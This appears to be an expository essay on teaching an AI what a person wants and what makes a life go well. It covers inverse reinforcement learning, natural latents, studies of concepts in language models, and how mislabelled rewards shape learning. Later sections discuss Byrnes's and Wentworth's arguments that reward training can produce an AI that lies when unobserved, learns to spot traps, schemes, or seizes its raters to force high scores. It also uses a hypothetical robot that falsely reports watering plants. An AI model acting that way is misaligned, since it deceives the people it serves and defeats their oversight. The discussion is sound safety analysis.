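The usual assumption is that people mostly choose what they want, with some randomness. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at nearly the same formula for it. The probability of choosing action *a* is

exp(Q(a)/σ) / (sum of exp(Q(b)/σ) over all available actions b)

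where *Q* is how much the person values an action, counting its later effects, and σ is the amount of randomness. If Ruth takes tea on nine days out of ten, she values tea above coffee by σ times the logarithm of 9, about 2.2σ. If she tended to choose what she wanted less, the same nine days would give −2.2σ.

The assumption can work well in a narrow setting. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred travellers' preferences between routes from 110 million Google Maps trips, and used them to recommend routes that were 16 to 24% better by the project's measure. But people also make mistakes that aren't random. The man with the petrol will reach for the bottle every time, and a method that allows only for random mistakes will infer that he likes petrol. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a driver doesn't notice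 everything on the road. A method that assumes full attention may fit the driving by adding a reward for crossing patches of ice.

Another approach is to start where people's aims are obvious. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work of this kind, including a study that estimated drivers' skill by assuming they didn't want to hit obstacles. Once researchers know how somebody acts on known aims, they can infer unknown ones, provided the person makes the same sort of mistake in both settings. Researchers can also assume that people improve. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied how to infer the aims of someone who starts out acting badly and gets better. They proved guarantees for some methods and showed that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

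The petrol case calls for assumptions about beliefs. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) treat a person's rating as a sum over features, multiplying how strongly the person believes each feature is present by how much they like it. The real value of the outcome is the same sum, calculated with the features that are actually present. In an experiment they cite, people watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes rewarded it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If the trainers know that a viewer believed the ball was in the hand, they can credit the reward to grasping the ball rather than to placing the hand in front of it.

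If the two features are gin and petrol, the man's rating of the bottle reveals only how much he likes gin, because he believes the bottle contains only gin. Repeating the rating won't reveal how he feels about petrol. For that, the trainer needs him to rate something he believes is petrol, such as the contents of a petrol can. Lang and Forré prove more generally that if someone's beliefs across everything they rate cover all the combinations of features that can occur, their ratings determine the real value of every outcome. To use this result, the trainer must already know the features and what the person believes in each case, although the theory can tolerate some inexact models of these. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour only partly determines an agent's world model, so behaviour alone won't supply these beliefs.

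A commenter gave Demski a different reply, based on shard theory. On this view, an influence that reliably pushes someone towards ice cream is a shard for ice cream, not an "anti-ice-cream shard" that always pushes the wrong way by mistake. So in people, goals and rationality aren't fully separate. This rules out the coffee drinker who always picks tea. It doesn't help with Alice, whose two possible aims both fit an ordinary way of choosing and differ only in what she believes about Bob's hand.

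People do agree fairly often about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. This is mildly encouraging for a robot like Ruth's. Human writing is full of remarks about what people want, and a model that learned to predict those remarks could also learn the shared assumptions, though whether trained models do so is an empirical question. The trainers would add assumptions of their own, because each time they reward the robot for taking the petrol away, they apply a rule for correcting mistakes, even if they have never stated it.

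### Wants that nobody has shown

Even a perfect interpreter of Ruth's behaviour would see only a small part of what she values, because she has never had occasion to show the rest. De Font-Reaulx, for example, would not like a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. He calls this the value generalization problem, and thinks it grows with the AI's powers, since an AI that can affect more things needs to know how people feel about more things. Statistics about other people can help predict someone's taste in music, but they are less useful for highly personal matters and useless for events that have never happened.

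He argues that people solve the problem all the time. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because a scorpion threatens things that almost anyone values, such as health. Many values derive from others in this way, and somebody who knows the basic ones and the person's beliefs can generate the rest. As a formula, the value of an outcome *o* is

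V(o) = r(o) + (sum of the differences that o makes to other valued outcomes)

where r(o) is the value that *o* has for its own sake. The person's own beliefs supply the probabilities behind each difference. Suppose that Miriam rates having flu at −100, and believes that a vaccination cuts her risk from 10% to 2%. The vaccination then gains 8 points from flu. If she rates a sore arm at −1, its total value to her is 7. If she thought that she was immune already, it would be −1.

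We can also reason backwards, from seeing Miriam get vaccinated to concluding that she doesn't want flu. A method that gives each outcome a single number can't make that inference. It may record that she likes being vaccinated, but not why, so a robot that learned this might keep booking vaccinations after flu had died out.

The formula also handles the gin drinker, who values the bottle only because he believes that drinking from it means drinking gin. If the robot replaces that belief with the truth and recalculates, the bottle loses its value, while the value of gin stays the same. This calculation applies Williams's rule numerically, but it works only if the robot can tell which values are basic and which are derived.

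Deriving a person's values from a few basic ones may be difficult. De Font-Reaulx rejects the common view that human values are irreducibly complex, and his scorpion and vaccine examples are persuasive. But his own list of things people value includes fast cars, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and Liverpool scoring, and it isn't obvious that these derive from a few basic values. If shard theory is right, some values will also outlast the reasons people first had for them. Someone may take up running for their health and after ten years simply want to run, so a robot that treated the running as a means to health would misread them. The method also needs a few correctly identified values to start from, and someone who has Alice's aim backwards will derive other mistakes from it.

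### What flourishing could refer to

Williams allows that a person may have no interest in something they need, and gives the example of someone who consistently and persuasively denies any wish to preserve their health. He says we usually suspect such a person of wanting to be well at some level. But if they really don't, and no amount of deliberation from their existing motives would change that, in his sense they have no reason to take the medicine they need. Many people would still say the medicine would be good for them, which is a judgement about flourishing rather than wants.

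Philosophers usually sort accounts of well-being into three kinds. On the pleasure account, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good to the person living it. On the desire account, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, though many versions count only the wants the person would still have if better informed. On the list account, some things, typically including health, knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

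Suppose Ruth has exchanged letters for years with a man in Canada whom she considers her closest friend. He doesn't exist, and a neighbour writes the letters as a joke. The letters delight her, so on the pleasure account this part of her life is going very well. On the desire account it is going badly because she wanted a friend and doesn't have one, and on the list account it is going badly because she lacks both friendship and the truth. Then she finds out, thinks it over, and decides she would like the letters to continue anyway. She is now knowingly getting what she wants, so this part of her life is going well on the desire account too, but on the list account she still lacks a friend.

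The accounts also differ in what a robot has to model. Under the pleasure account, the robot must infer how Ruth feels, but it doesn't need to track whether her beliefs are true. It can't simply infer her pleasure from her wants, because psychologists find that people can want things without liking them. The desire account faces the pointers problem and the difficulty with behaviour in full. A list avoids much of that, since a robot can check on Ruth's health or discover who writes the letters without knowing what she wants, but somebody has to decide what belongs on the list.

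The three accounts agree on an ordinary day. Dinner with old friends is pleasant, Ruth wants to go, and friendship is on the list. A trainer who rewards the robot only for arranging such dinners will strengthen all three concepts together, just as rewards for real diamonds strengthened "shiny" along with "diamond". Ruth's letters would make a good contrast case, but the trainer would first have to decide whether the robot should tell her about the neighbour.

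## Whether trained models hold usable concepts of wants and flourishing

Rewards can strengthen a concept of what Ruth wants only if her robot already has one. For diamonds, Turner relied on the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. His method carries over to people only if the hypothesis is also true of wants and flourishing.

### When two minds must share a concept

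Some everyday evidence supports the hypothesis. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the likely meanings before hearing the words. Researchers also find inside neural networks many concepts that people recognise. But two models can make exactly the same predictions and still work quite differently inside, so it would help to know which concepts they are bound to share.

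Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent has a latent variable that accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could work out the value of hers, whatever variable Bob happens to use. She can be sure of this only if her variable Λ meets two conditions:

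- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. One example is the temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container. You can measure it from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once you know it, knowing the exact motions of the molecules in one corner barely helps you predict those in another.

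Bob's variable accounts for everything the two parts share. Alice can determine hers from either part, so the parts share it, and Bob's variable must contain it. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, and Alice's variable can be a function of his in both cases only if each part alone determines it.

The theorem also covers cases that meet its conditions only approximately, as real ones do. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process with the same coin. Given the second batch, she has about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias can name the more frequent side with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

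Whether a variable is natural also depends on how one divides the world into parts. For example, a single roll is very weak evidence of whether a die is loaded, but the first 500 rolls and the last 500 lead to nearly the same conclusion.

### A diamond, a want and a good life

If a jeweller cuts a rough diamond in two, either half is enough to show that the stone was diamond. Because of this redundancy, any mind that can account for everything the halves have in common must be able to tell that they are diamond. Mediation holds a little less well, since the halves also share a tint and a history that being diamond doesn't explain, but the conclusion needs only redundancy. Unfortunately, some proxies are just as redundant. Either half of a good imitation is enough to show that the stone looked like diamond, so we should expect the network to have the concept "looks like a diamond" too.

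Ruth's wish for tea this afternoon is a harder case. The parts here are clues such as her words and her expression. What she wants explains much of the connection between them, so mediation may hold roughly, but neither clue is conclusive. Suppose she wants tea on half of all afternoons, and each clue alone gives the right answer 80% of the time. Each clue then leaves 0.72 bits of doubt. The theorem allows twice that, 1.44 bits, but the whole question contains only 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Each clue would have to be right about 89% of the time before it guaranteed anything. For the diamond, if each half gave the right answer 99.9% of the time, the limit would be about 0.02 bits. The robot may still form the concept of what Ruth wants, as people do, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

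We should expect a model of Ruth to represent her lasting preferences more reliably than what she wants at four o'clock today. One afternoon is weak evidence of how fond she is of tea, but observing her from January to June would give much the same estimate as observing her from July to December, just as two long runs of rolls give much the same estimate of a loaded die's bias.

In both halves of the year, though, she tends to pick tea. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the same choices can fit opposite aims, depending on how she chooses, so a variable that a model recovers only from her choices isn't enough to identify her aim. Likewise, a robot that has only seen the man with the petrol reach for his bottle can explain this by supposing that he likes that bottle. His wish for gin becomes the better explanation once the robot also has to account for what he does on other evenings and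 with other bottles, and for his expression when he smells the petrol.

Flourishing can fail both conditions. Suppose, as on the list account, that a woman's flourishing is the total of separate goods, which are her health, her friendships and her work. We can't tell from her health whether she has friends, so no part alone gives the total. Knowing the total also makes each part informative about the others. If her life is going well although her health is poor, her friendships or her work must be going very well. The pleasure account does better, because a general mood might show in someone's sleep, appetite and voice, much as temperature shows throughout a gas. But there may be no general mood, just as there may be no single condition behind the symptoms of depression.

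A network that learns from text also has to predict what people say about how lives are going. For such a network, the parts could be different people's verdicts on the same life. If people agreed enough that the rest could be predicted from any one verdict, "what people would call a good life" would be close to a natural latent, even if flourishing is a jumble in the lives themselves.

### How far people share concepts

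For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Each person answered 36 questions about one animal or one politician, twice each. People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, but two people chosen at random agreed only about half the time.

The researchers then grouped people who answered alike, using a statistical method that keeps the number of groups small unless the answers support more. They found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The chance that two people held the same version ranged from 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians. People were mostly unaware of these differences. Over most of the range of actual agreement, they guessed that about two thirds of others would agree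 with them.

People who disagree about what a penguin most resembles will still point to the same birds, so they could still train a robot to find penguins. The kind of thing they disagree about matters more. In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged whether various adjectives applied. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided over whether seals are graceful. They also agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but not on whether he is interesting. Judgements of flourishing are mostly evaluations, and these examples suggest that people disagree more when they evaluate things than when they describe them, though the examples are few and "humble" is an evaluation too.

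People's ideas of happiness have something in common. *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts* reports a test in which a classifier learned the patterns of brain activity for 28 concepts from all but one participant, then tried to identify the concepts from the remaining person's data. Guessing would score 0.5. The classifier averaged 0.74 for English speakers, and it scored 0.76 on happiness for Mandarin speakers. It could usually tell happiness from ideas as different as gravity and gossip, but this doesn't mean that two people would agree on whether Ruth is happy if her closest friend is someone a neighbour made up.

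### What language models have picked up

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini with people on about 4,442 words. People had already rated these words on scales such as how exciting each one is, or how strongly one experiences it through smell or torso movements. The researchers gave the models the same instructions and checked, for each model and scale, whether the model's ratings were as close to a person's as another person's were.

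On scales that don't ask about the senses or the body, such as excitement and pleasantness, they found no sign in 16 of 28 comparisons that the model did worse than people. The same was true in 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. GPT-4 kept up with people on all seven scales unrelated to the senses or the body.

Models of that generation therefore matched people better on how pleasant a thing is than on how it feels to the touch, which is encouraging if the training target is a concept about people. The sensory gap may also be temporary. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's sensory ratings. But a model can rate the word "holiday" as people do and still be unable to tell whether a particular person wants one.

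Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, set a harder test for 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They asked each model for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into bodily experience, inner states and emotions, social matters, and word association, then compared the mix for each word with the mix in people's answers. The best model reached a correlation of about 0.37 with people, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97 with each other. In a second experiment with other words, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91. The models listed far more word associations and far fewer feelings than people did, and larger models were not reliably closer to people.

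The results changed when the researchers directly asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including emotion and morality. The best model scored 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for humans, and larger models did better on this task. So the models can identify fairly well which words relate to feelings, but they use that information much less than people do when they aren't asked for it.

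If the same is true when a model chooses actions, it matters for reinforcement, because a reward mainly strengthens whatever was active when the agent acted. Ruth's robot could have a good concept of what she wants and still fetch her tea every day only because it associates four o'clock with tea. The rewards would then not strengthen the concept. A trainer might have the robot state what Ruth wants before it acts, much as Turner planned to put a label under the stone. But the robot could learn to act on whatever it had just said, which would make the stated want a new proxy.

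Chlapanis and colleagues also found that the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, perhaps because all of them had learned mainly by predicting text. Wentworth and Lorell count agreement between networks as evidence that minds converge on the same concepts, but these networks converged on a pattern that people don't share. Robots could therefore all share the same wrong idea of flourishing.

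Later training may also narrow a model's concepts. Developers commonly train a language model further on judgements by people or other AIs about which of two answers is better. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compared five pairs of small open models, in which one model had received more of this preference training than the other. To simulate a population, the researchers had each model answer many times, either with more randomness or as a person of a given age, race, occupation and home town. They asked the questions about animals and politicians that Marti and colleagues had used, and also had the models name a colour for each of 199 words.

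Among the human participants, the estimated probability that more than one version of a concept existed was 69% for politicians and 43% for animals. Only a few models without preference training reached the human level on these questions, and none did on colours. The preference-trained models were generally even less diverse. Putting unrelated or scrambled text before a question varied the answers more than describing a person did.

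This could be a problem for Ruth, who needs a robot that understands what she in particular means by a quiet evening. If preference training pulls the robot towards one standard idea of that, it may become more agreeable to most people and less useful to her. However, the models had only 7 billion parameters each, and a one-line description of a person gives a model much less information than a year in her house would.

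Chlapanis and colleagues looked for concepts directly inside Google's Gemma models using sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activity into features that people can interpret. Some features tracked how social or how bodily a word's meaning was, and turning them up made the model list more properties of that kind. The researchers also cite work that located emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. These findings make it more plausible that a network represents what people feel. But to serve Ruth, a network also has to track whose feelings they are and what she wants done about them, and a feature for "social" doesn't represent either of those things.

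### Learning the concept early

In an essay on whether AIs will be too alien to be safe, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, argues that the order of training helps. A language model first learns from a vast amount of human writing, so it has to understand very early what people mean by helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Trainers can then at least aim its motives at concepts it already has. Natural selection couldn't aim people's motives directly at spreading their genes, he argues, because nobody had a concept of genetic fitness until quite recently.

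Carlsmith is also encouraged by how well fairly basic training methods have worked, including on inputs somewhat unlike those in training. He still finds it quite plausible that AIs built this way have strange motives and will continue to have them.

If a model learns these concepts from text, it has them before it receives its first reward, which eases the problem of timing. But people also write a great deal about teachers, examiners and how to please them, so the model may learn the concept of "what the trainer likes to see" just as early.

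Carlsmith also needs less accurate concepts than a trainer who aimed at flourishing would. He wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thinks this leaves room for error, just as an image classifier can be reliable enough to use without matching people on every picture. He accepts that slightly wrong values would lead to a roughly worthless world if an AI pursued its own long-term goals as hard as it could. A model's concept of flourishing may therefore be accurate enough for giving advice but not for running a country.

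One way to test whether a model understands flourishing is to ask it about odd cases. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make a brain-like AI safe, argues that strange science-fiction scenarios aren't new to language models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He is answering readers he expects to object that the models judge such scenarios perfectly well, and to cite Beren Millidge's essay *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* in support. He says a truly new case would be as unfamiliar to the model as the present day would be to an ancient Egyptian.

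This is a good objection to the test, but it doesn't show that models lack the concept. Most of what Ruth will ever want is well within what people have written about. A fairer test of the larger claim would be to train a model only on text written before 1900, ask it how well various people's lives are going today, and compare its judgments with those of people living now. Byrnes also suspects that words like "flourishing" make this kind of extrapolation look easier than it is.

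A commenter on Byrnes's post thought he was underrating what models can learn from culture. The commenter argued that models like Claude Opus already reason through somewhat unfamiliar cases using moral intuitions from human writing and later training. People also get much of their morality from culture, the commenter said, since for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even when they saw it every day. Byrnes thinks that when people meet a strange case, they keep checking it against inborn social reactions, which an AI would lack unless somebody built them in. Text may contain most of what a model needs to judge how well a life is going if the commenter is right. But on Byrnes's view, a model could learn all of people's past moral judgments and still lack the reactions they would use to judge a new case.

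### Having a concept and being moved by it

A successful swindler understands very well what his victims want. A model could likewise predict a person's wishes perfectly and do nothing to fulfill them. Carlsmith grants that knowing what "helpful" means is different from being motivated to help.

Byrnes attributes knowing and wanting to two separate learning processes. If someone tells him that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, his world model changes but his desires stay the same. If he tries a new activity and enjoys it, he comes to want to do it again. Learning to predict text is like learning about Kampala. It can give a model a detailed idea of flourishing that has no valence, the positive or negative value that a brain or agent gives to a thought.

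Text may therefore supply the concept, but the rewards still have to favour it over similar concepts. Wentworth once suggested that an accurate model of human values might be simpler than the main alternative, a detailed model of how the trainers collected their data, and that training could be made to favour the simpler one. Byrnes doubts that the intended concept is generally simpler. An agent has to model what the other person believes to follow either "don't be misleading" or "don't get caught being misleading". He is fairly sure that it would learn the second rule first, because people get annoyed when they catch someone misleading them, and the agent sees that annoyance. Similarly, "Ruth gets what she wants" and "Ruth has no complaints" require much the same understanding of Ruth, but her complaints are much easier to observe.

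## Making training cases when the target is a person's wants

Ruth's trainer can find or arrange occasions when her wish for tea doesn't match its usual signs, but can't replace the wish itself the way Turner's trainers replace a diamond with a sapphire. On an ordinary day, four signs usually show what Ruth wants: what she says, what she reaches for, whether she smiles, and what most people would want in her place.

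### Contrast cases for Ruth

In each case below, the robot could do something for Ruth, and at least one sign is misleading about whether she wants it.

| Case | What the robot could do | Does she want it? | Signs that mislead | How the trainer would know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | Pass her the jar she thinks holds sugar, which holds salt | No | Her words, her reach | The trainer filled the jar, and she has taken sugar for years |
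| Politeness | Cut her another slice of her niece's seed cake | No | Her words, her reach, her smile, most people's tastes | She has said in private that she can't stand caraway |
| Changed mind | Call the taxi she asked for this morning | No | Her earlier words | The trainer asks again just before the robot would call |
| Pressure | Put her piano up for sale while her son urges her to agree | No | Her words, her reach for the pen | What she said before he raised it, and what she says after he leaves |
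| No words for it | Turn on the radio in the next room, as her late husband used to | Yes | Her words ("I'm fine"), her lack of a smile, most people's liking for quiet | On evenings with the radio on she settles, and on evenings without it she wanders about |

The jar gives the strongest label because the trainer knows something about it that Ruth doesn't, as with the man who mistook petrol for gin. With the cake and the piano, the trainer has only Ruth's conflicting statements, and has to prefer what she says in private to what she says in company. That is usually sensible, but her son may have persuaded her that the piano should go, and pride may make her deny it once he has left. The trainer has to decide where persuasion ends and pressure begins before giving any reward. The radio gives the weakest label, since something can soothe her without her having wanted it beforehand.

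Before each case begins, Ruth could write down what she wants on a slip that the trainer opens afterwards. The slip would settle the cake, the piano and the jar, because for the jar she would write "sugar". It would miss any later change of mind, and she would never write about the radio. A robot that learned to do whatever Ruth would write on the slip would serve her well but leave the radio off.

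In these cases, the robot also needs evidence of what the person wants. A robot can see that a sapphire isn't a diamond, but if it has never heard Ruth complain about caraway, a penalty for cutting the cake teaches it only to avoid cutting cake. If it has heard her complain, its world model can already represent that she doesn't want the slice, and the penalty then acts on that representation.

In every row of the table, Ruth says something other than what she wants, so a robot trained only on these cases would learn to do the opposite of what she says. The trainer also has to include many ordinary afternoons when she asks for tea and wants it, or turns it down because she doesn't want it.

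### Random and systematic mistakes

Trainers will mislabel some cases, and the effect depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose the robot does something for Ruth. One feature of the situation is whether she wants it, and another is whether she says she does. Each is +1 if true and −1 if false. The reward is +1 if the trainer thinks she wanted it and −1 if not. The pull on a feature is the average, over many cases, of the reward times the feature's value. It is proportional to how fast the feature's weight grows at first under the update rule used for diamonds.

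Suppose Ruth's words match her wants in 90% of cases, and the trainer mislabels her wants in 10% of cases. If the mistakes are random, the reward matches her wants 90% of the time, so the pull on "wants" is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The reward matches her words when her words and the trainer's label are both right or both wrong, which happens in 82% of cases, so the pull on "says" is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64.

Now suppose the trainer labels each case by what the person says she wants. The trainer still mislabels 10% of cases, but they are exactly the cases in which her words don't match her wants.

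| | Pull on "wants" | Pull on "says" |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Trainer goes by her words | 0.8 | 1.0 |

After 100 batches of updates, with a step size of 1 and each batch's changes averaged over its cases, the robot that trained on random mistakes does what Ruth wants in 92% of the cases where her words conflict with her wants. The robot whose trainer went by her words follows her words in 94% of those cases.

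Turner's view that occasional mistakes do little harm holds up well when the mistakes are random. At an error rate of *e*, the pull on "wants" is 1 − 2*e* and the pull on "says" is four fifths of that, so "wants" stays ahead even if the trainer gets 30% of labels wrong. It also doesn't take many cases. With 50 supervised approaches, the smallest number Turner had in mind, "says" would come out ahead by chance only about once in a hundred tries.

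Turner's view does much worse when the trainer goes by Ruth's words. He expected mistakes to weaken the intended value smoothly. The mistakes here weaken it no more than random ones do, since the pull on "wants" is 0.8 either way, but they give her words a stronger pull. Turner could reply that he never asked for a robot with only one value, and this robot does have some concern for what Ruth wants. But that concern only makes a difference when her wants and her words conflict, and in nearly all of those cases the robot follows her words.

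Labelling more cases by Ruth's words doesn't help, because the same mistake recurs. The trainer needs correctly labelled cases in which her words and her wants conflict. For every 1,000 cases labelled by her words, about 100 reward the wrong feature, so the trainer needs more than 100 correctly labelled conflicts to reward her wants more often than her words. These cases also have to cover different kinds of conflict. If they all involve a polite guest, the robot can do well by learning "do what she says unless there is company", and it would still pass her the salt when she is alone and asks for that jar.

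### Where systematic mistakes come from

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a 2023 dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, starts from Yudkowsky's claim that most rating mistakes are of the harmful kind. Human raters err in simple, predictable ways, so the best explanation of their ratings includes the errors. Tyre asks why a reward that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be a disaster. Wentworth answers that a reward that was only slightly off everywhere would be fine, but in some situations people's ratings are nowhere near what they want.

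His everyday examples concern happiness, so they are more relevant to flourishing than to the tea example. He spends 95% of a day at a theme park queuing, but the queues make up perhaps 30% of his memory of it. People also misjudge what will make them happy, and often don't notice that they are in a bad mood because they are hungry. If a trainer asks Ruth every evening how her day went and rewards the robot based on her answer, the robot will learn to arrange days that she remembers well, which may not be her best days on the pleasure account of well-being.

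The trainer's beliefs about the robot can distort labels too. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that people's preferences about an agent's behaviour depend partly on what they believe it can do. A trainer who expects the robot to spill hot drinks might consistently reward it for bringing juice when Ruth wanted tea.

Developers often train a reward model, a program that learns from people's judgements and then assigns rewards in their place. A reward model can pick up habits of judgement nobody thought to test for, but researchers can look for these before using it to train anything. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues introduce feature imprint, a measure much like the pull above, meant to show how strongly a reward model has taken up the features its makers intended. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model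 Biases* (2026), one language model looks at sample answers and their scores and suggests what the reward model might be wrongly favouring. The researchers measure each suspected bias, and another language model uses the results to propose variations to test. Such tools could show Ruth's trainer that the reward model favours her words, but only someone who knows what she wanted can judge when that is wrong.

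### The proxy that contrast cases can't remove

No contrast case can train the robot to ignore whether the trainer will catch it. Suppose the robot sometimes tells Ruth that it has watered her plants when it hasn't. Out of 100 such lies, the trainer catches and penalises 80, and rewards the other 20 because they sound like pleasant reports of work done. Then 80 of these rewards and penalties reinforce "don't mislead Ruth" and 20 weaken it, while all 100 reinforce "don't get caught misleading Ruth".

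Byrnes's core argument in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) is that rewards based only on outward behaviour support the intended rule most of the time but a worse rule all of the time, so the agent should eventually learn the worse one. He thinks an advanced AI trained this way would behave well while secretly looking for chances to misbehave. A commenter on *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a post about raters who can't see everything an AI does, gives the underlying reason, which is that if two outcomes differ in value but look the same to the rater, no reward based on what the rater sees can make the agent prefer the better one.

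The trainer might set a trap by telling the robot that nobody will check the plants and then checking them. This doesn't work as a contrast case for "getting caught", because the penalty shows the robot that it was caught. Byrnes expects the robot to conclude that it had misjudged its chances and to get better at telling traps from real opportunities. He compares it to a prisoner punished for several failed escapes. If a riot later leaves the guards dead, the door open and a bus waiting to take everyone abroad, nobody would expect a new dislike of escaping to keep the man in his cell.

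The comparison assumes part of its conclusion, since the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him. A young robot may have no settled wish to mislead anyone, and Turner wants to shape it at that stage, while penalties still change its inclinations. Even so, the 20 rewarded lies can make the robot inclined to mislead people, and traps remove that inclination only if they greatly outnumber the lies.

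Wentworth reaches a similar conclusion about ratings in general. He expects an AI to have both a roughly human concept of happiness and a concept of how its raters arrive at their scores, and to end up pursuing high scores rather than happiness because the scores determine its rewards. He argues that trainers could not prevent this by running simulations and penalising the AI whenever it seizes a simulated rater and forces a good score. An AI that understood the set-up, he says, would avoid doing so only because the real raters, outside the simulation, would mark it down. Outside the simulation, there are no further raters to mark it down, so the same reasoning would favour seizing the real ones.

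Tyre isn't convinced that training goes this way. He argues that early on, an AI has no detailed model of its raters, only particular verdicts and simple generalisations from them, such as that violating people's bodies is bad. Those generalisations may influence it before it forms any theory of the raters. He notes that this requires a rather exact amount of generalisation. An AI that generalises too little will learn not to stab people with pine-handled knives but see nothing wrong with using birch-handled ones, while one that generalises too much will learn to do whatever gets a good rating.

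### Is the intended concept simpler?

If two concepts earn the same or nearly the same reward, which one the network learns may depend on which is easier for it to use. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth hoped this would favor human values. A network that has learned to predict the world may already have a simple internal representation of them. Trainers then add labels so noisy that they fit human values about as well as they fit the labelling process. The network can score well by using the representation it already has, and may never learn that modelling the labelling process would score slightly better.

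Wentworth says that this needs data good enough to direct the network to human values but too poor to reveal the labelling process, and that there may be no such window. In the small model, the window is narrow. Suppose the robot gets a head start, with a weight of 1 on "wants" and 0 on "says", so that at first it does what Ruth wants in 73% of conflicts. The trainer then goes by her words again. If her words and wants conflict in only 1% of cases, the robot still does what she wants in 64% of conflicts after 100 batches. If they conflict in 10% of cases, the figure falls to 8%. It also falls to 8% at the 1% rate after 1,000 batches, because the head start wears away with the total number of wrongly labelled conflicts.

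Byrnes doubts there is any head start, because he expects an agent to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading". He adds that simplicity matters only as a tiebreaker. A game-playing AI can learn that touching Pac-Man's ghosts is bad except when they turn blue, so a far more capable one can learn that breaking rules is bad except when nobody will find out.

I find Byrnes more persuasive about long training on rewards that somebody can regularly fool than about the order in which a robot learns concepts. A robot that has read a great deal before its first reward has already encountered both honesty and ways to avoid getting caught, so it doesn't have to learn one before the other. Training would then favour the intended concept if the two rarely conflicted, if as many of the conflicts as possible were labelled correctly, and if the reward training was short, though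 short training would also leave less time to strengthen that concept.

Wentworth put the chance that a broad class of predictive networks would represent human values simply at about 70%, and the chance that training would then attach to that representation at only 10 to 20%. His main worry was that the people choosing among training methods would keep whichever systems seemed to work, whether or not they did. He later complained that nearly everyone had misread him. He was fairly confident that the things people care about, like trees and other people, are natural concepts, but much less confident that human values themselves are, since they differ more from one culture to another. By that reasoning, what a particular person wants falls somewhere in between, because it is a fact about one person but also about that person's values.

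A reviewer of Wentworth's essay illustrated the appeal of his idea with a stranger who doesn't speak your language and points to two power sockets. You assume the stranger means sockets, not places to keep a screwdriver away from. But the same reviewer thought that "human values", as people use the term, is a contradictory mess, and that an AI pursuing it would make a show of virtue and do little good. Another reviewer noted that a good predictive model reduces the number of labels a trainer needs, but never to zero, and that somebody still has to decide how those labels relate to what people value.

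Byrnes concludes that rewards should depend on what the agent is thinking as well as on what it does, as he believes human social drives do. A commenter on the same post asked whether his argument also applies to those rewards unless they are perfect, because an agent might get away with faking its thoughts. Reading the agent's thoughts would at least show the trainer some lies about the plants that no inspection of the plants would reveal.

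### Choosing the concept by hand

Another way to avoid bad labels is to use none. Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, suggests finding the concept "human flourishing" inside an AI and setting its valence directly. His plan is for a future AI that learns much as a brain does, with one part that produces thoughts and another that gives each thought a valence, or score. The AI then chooses plans whose thoughts score well.

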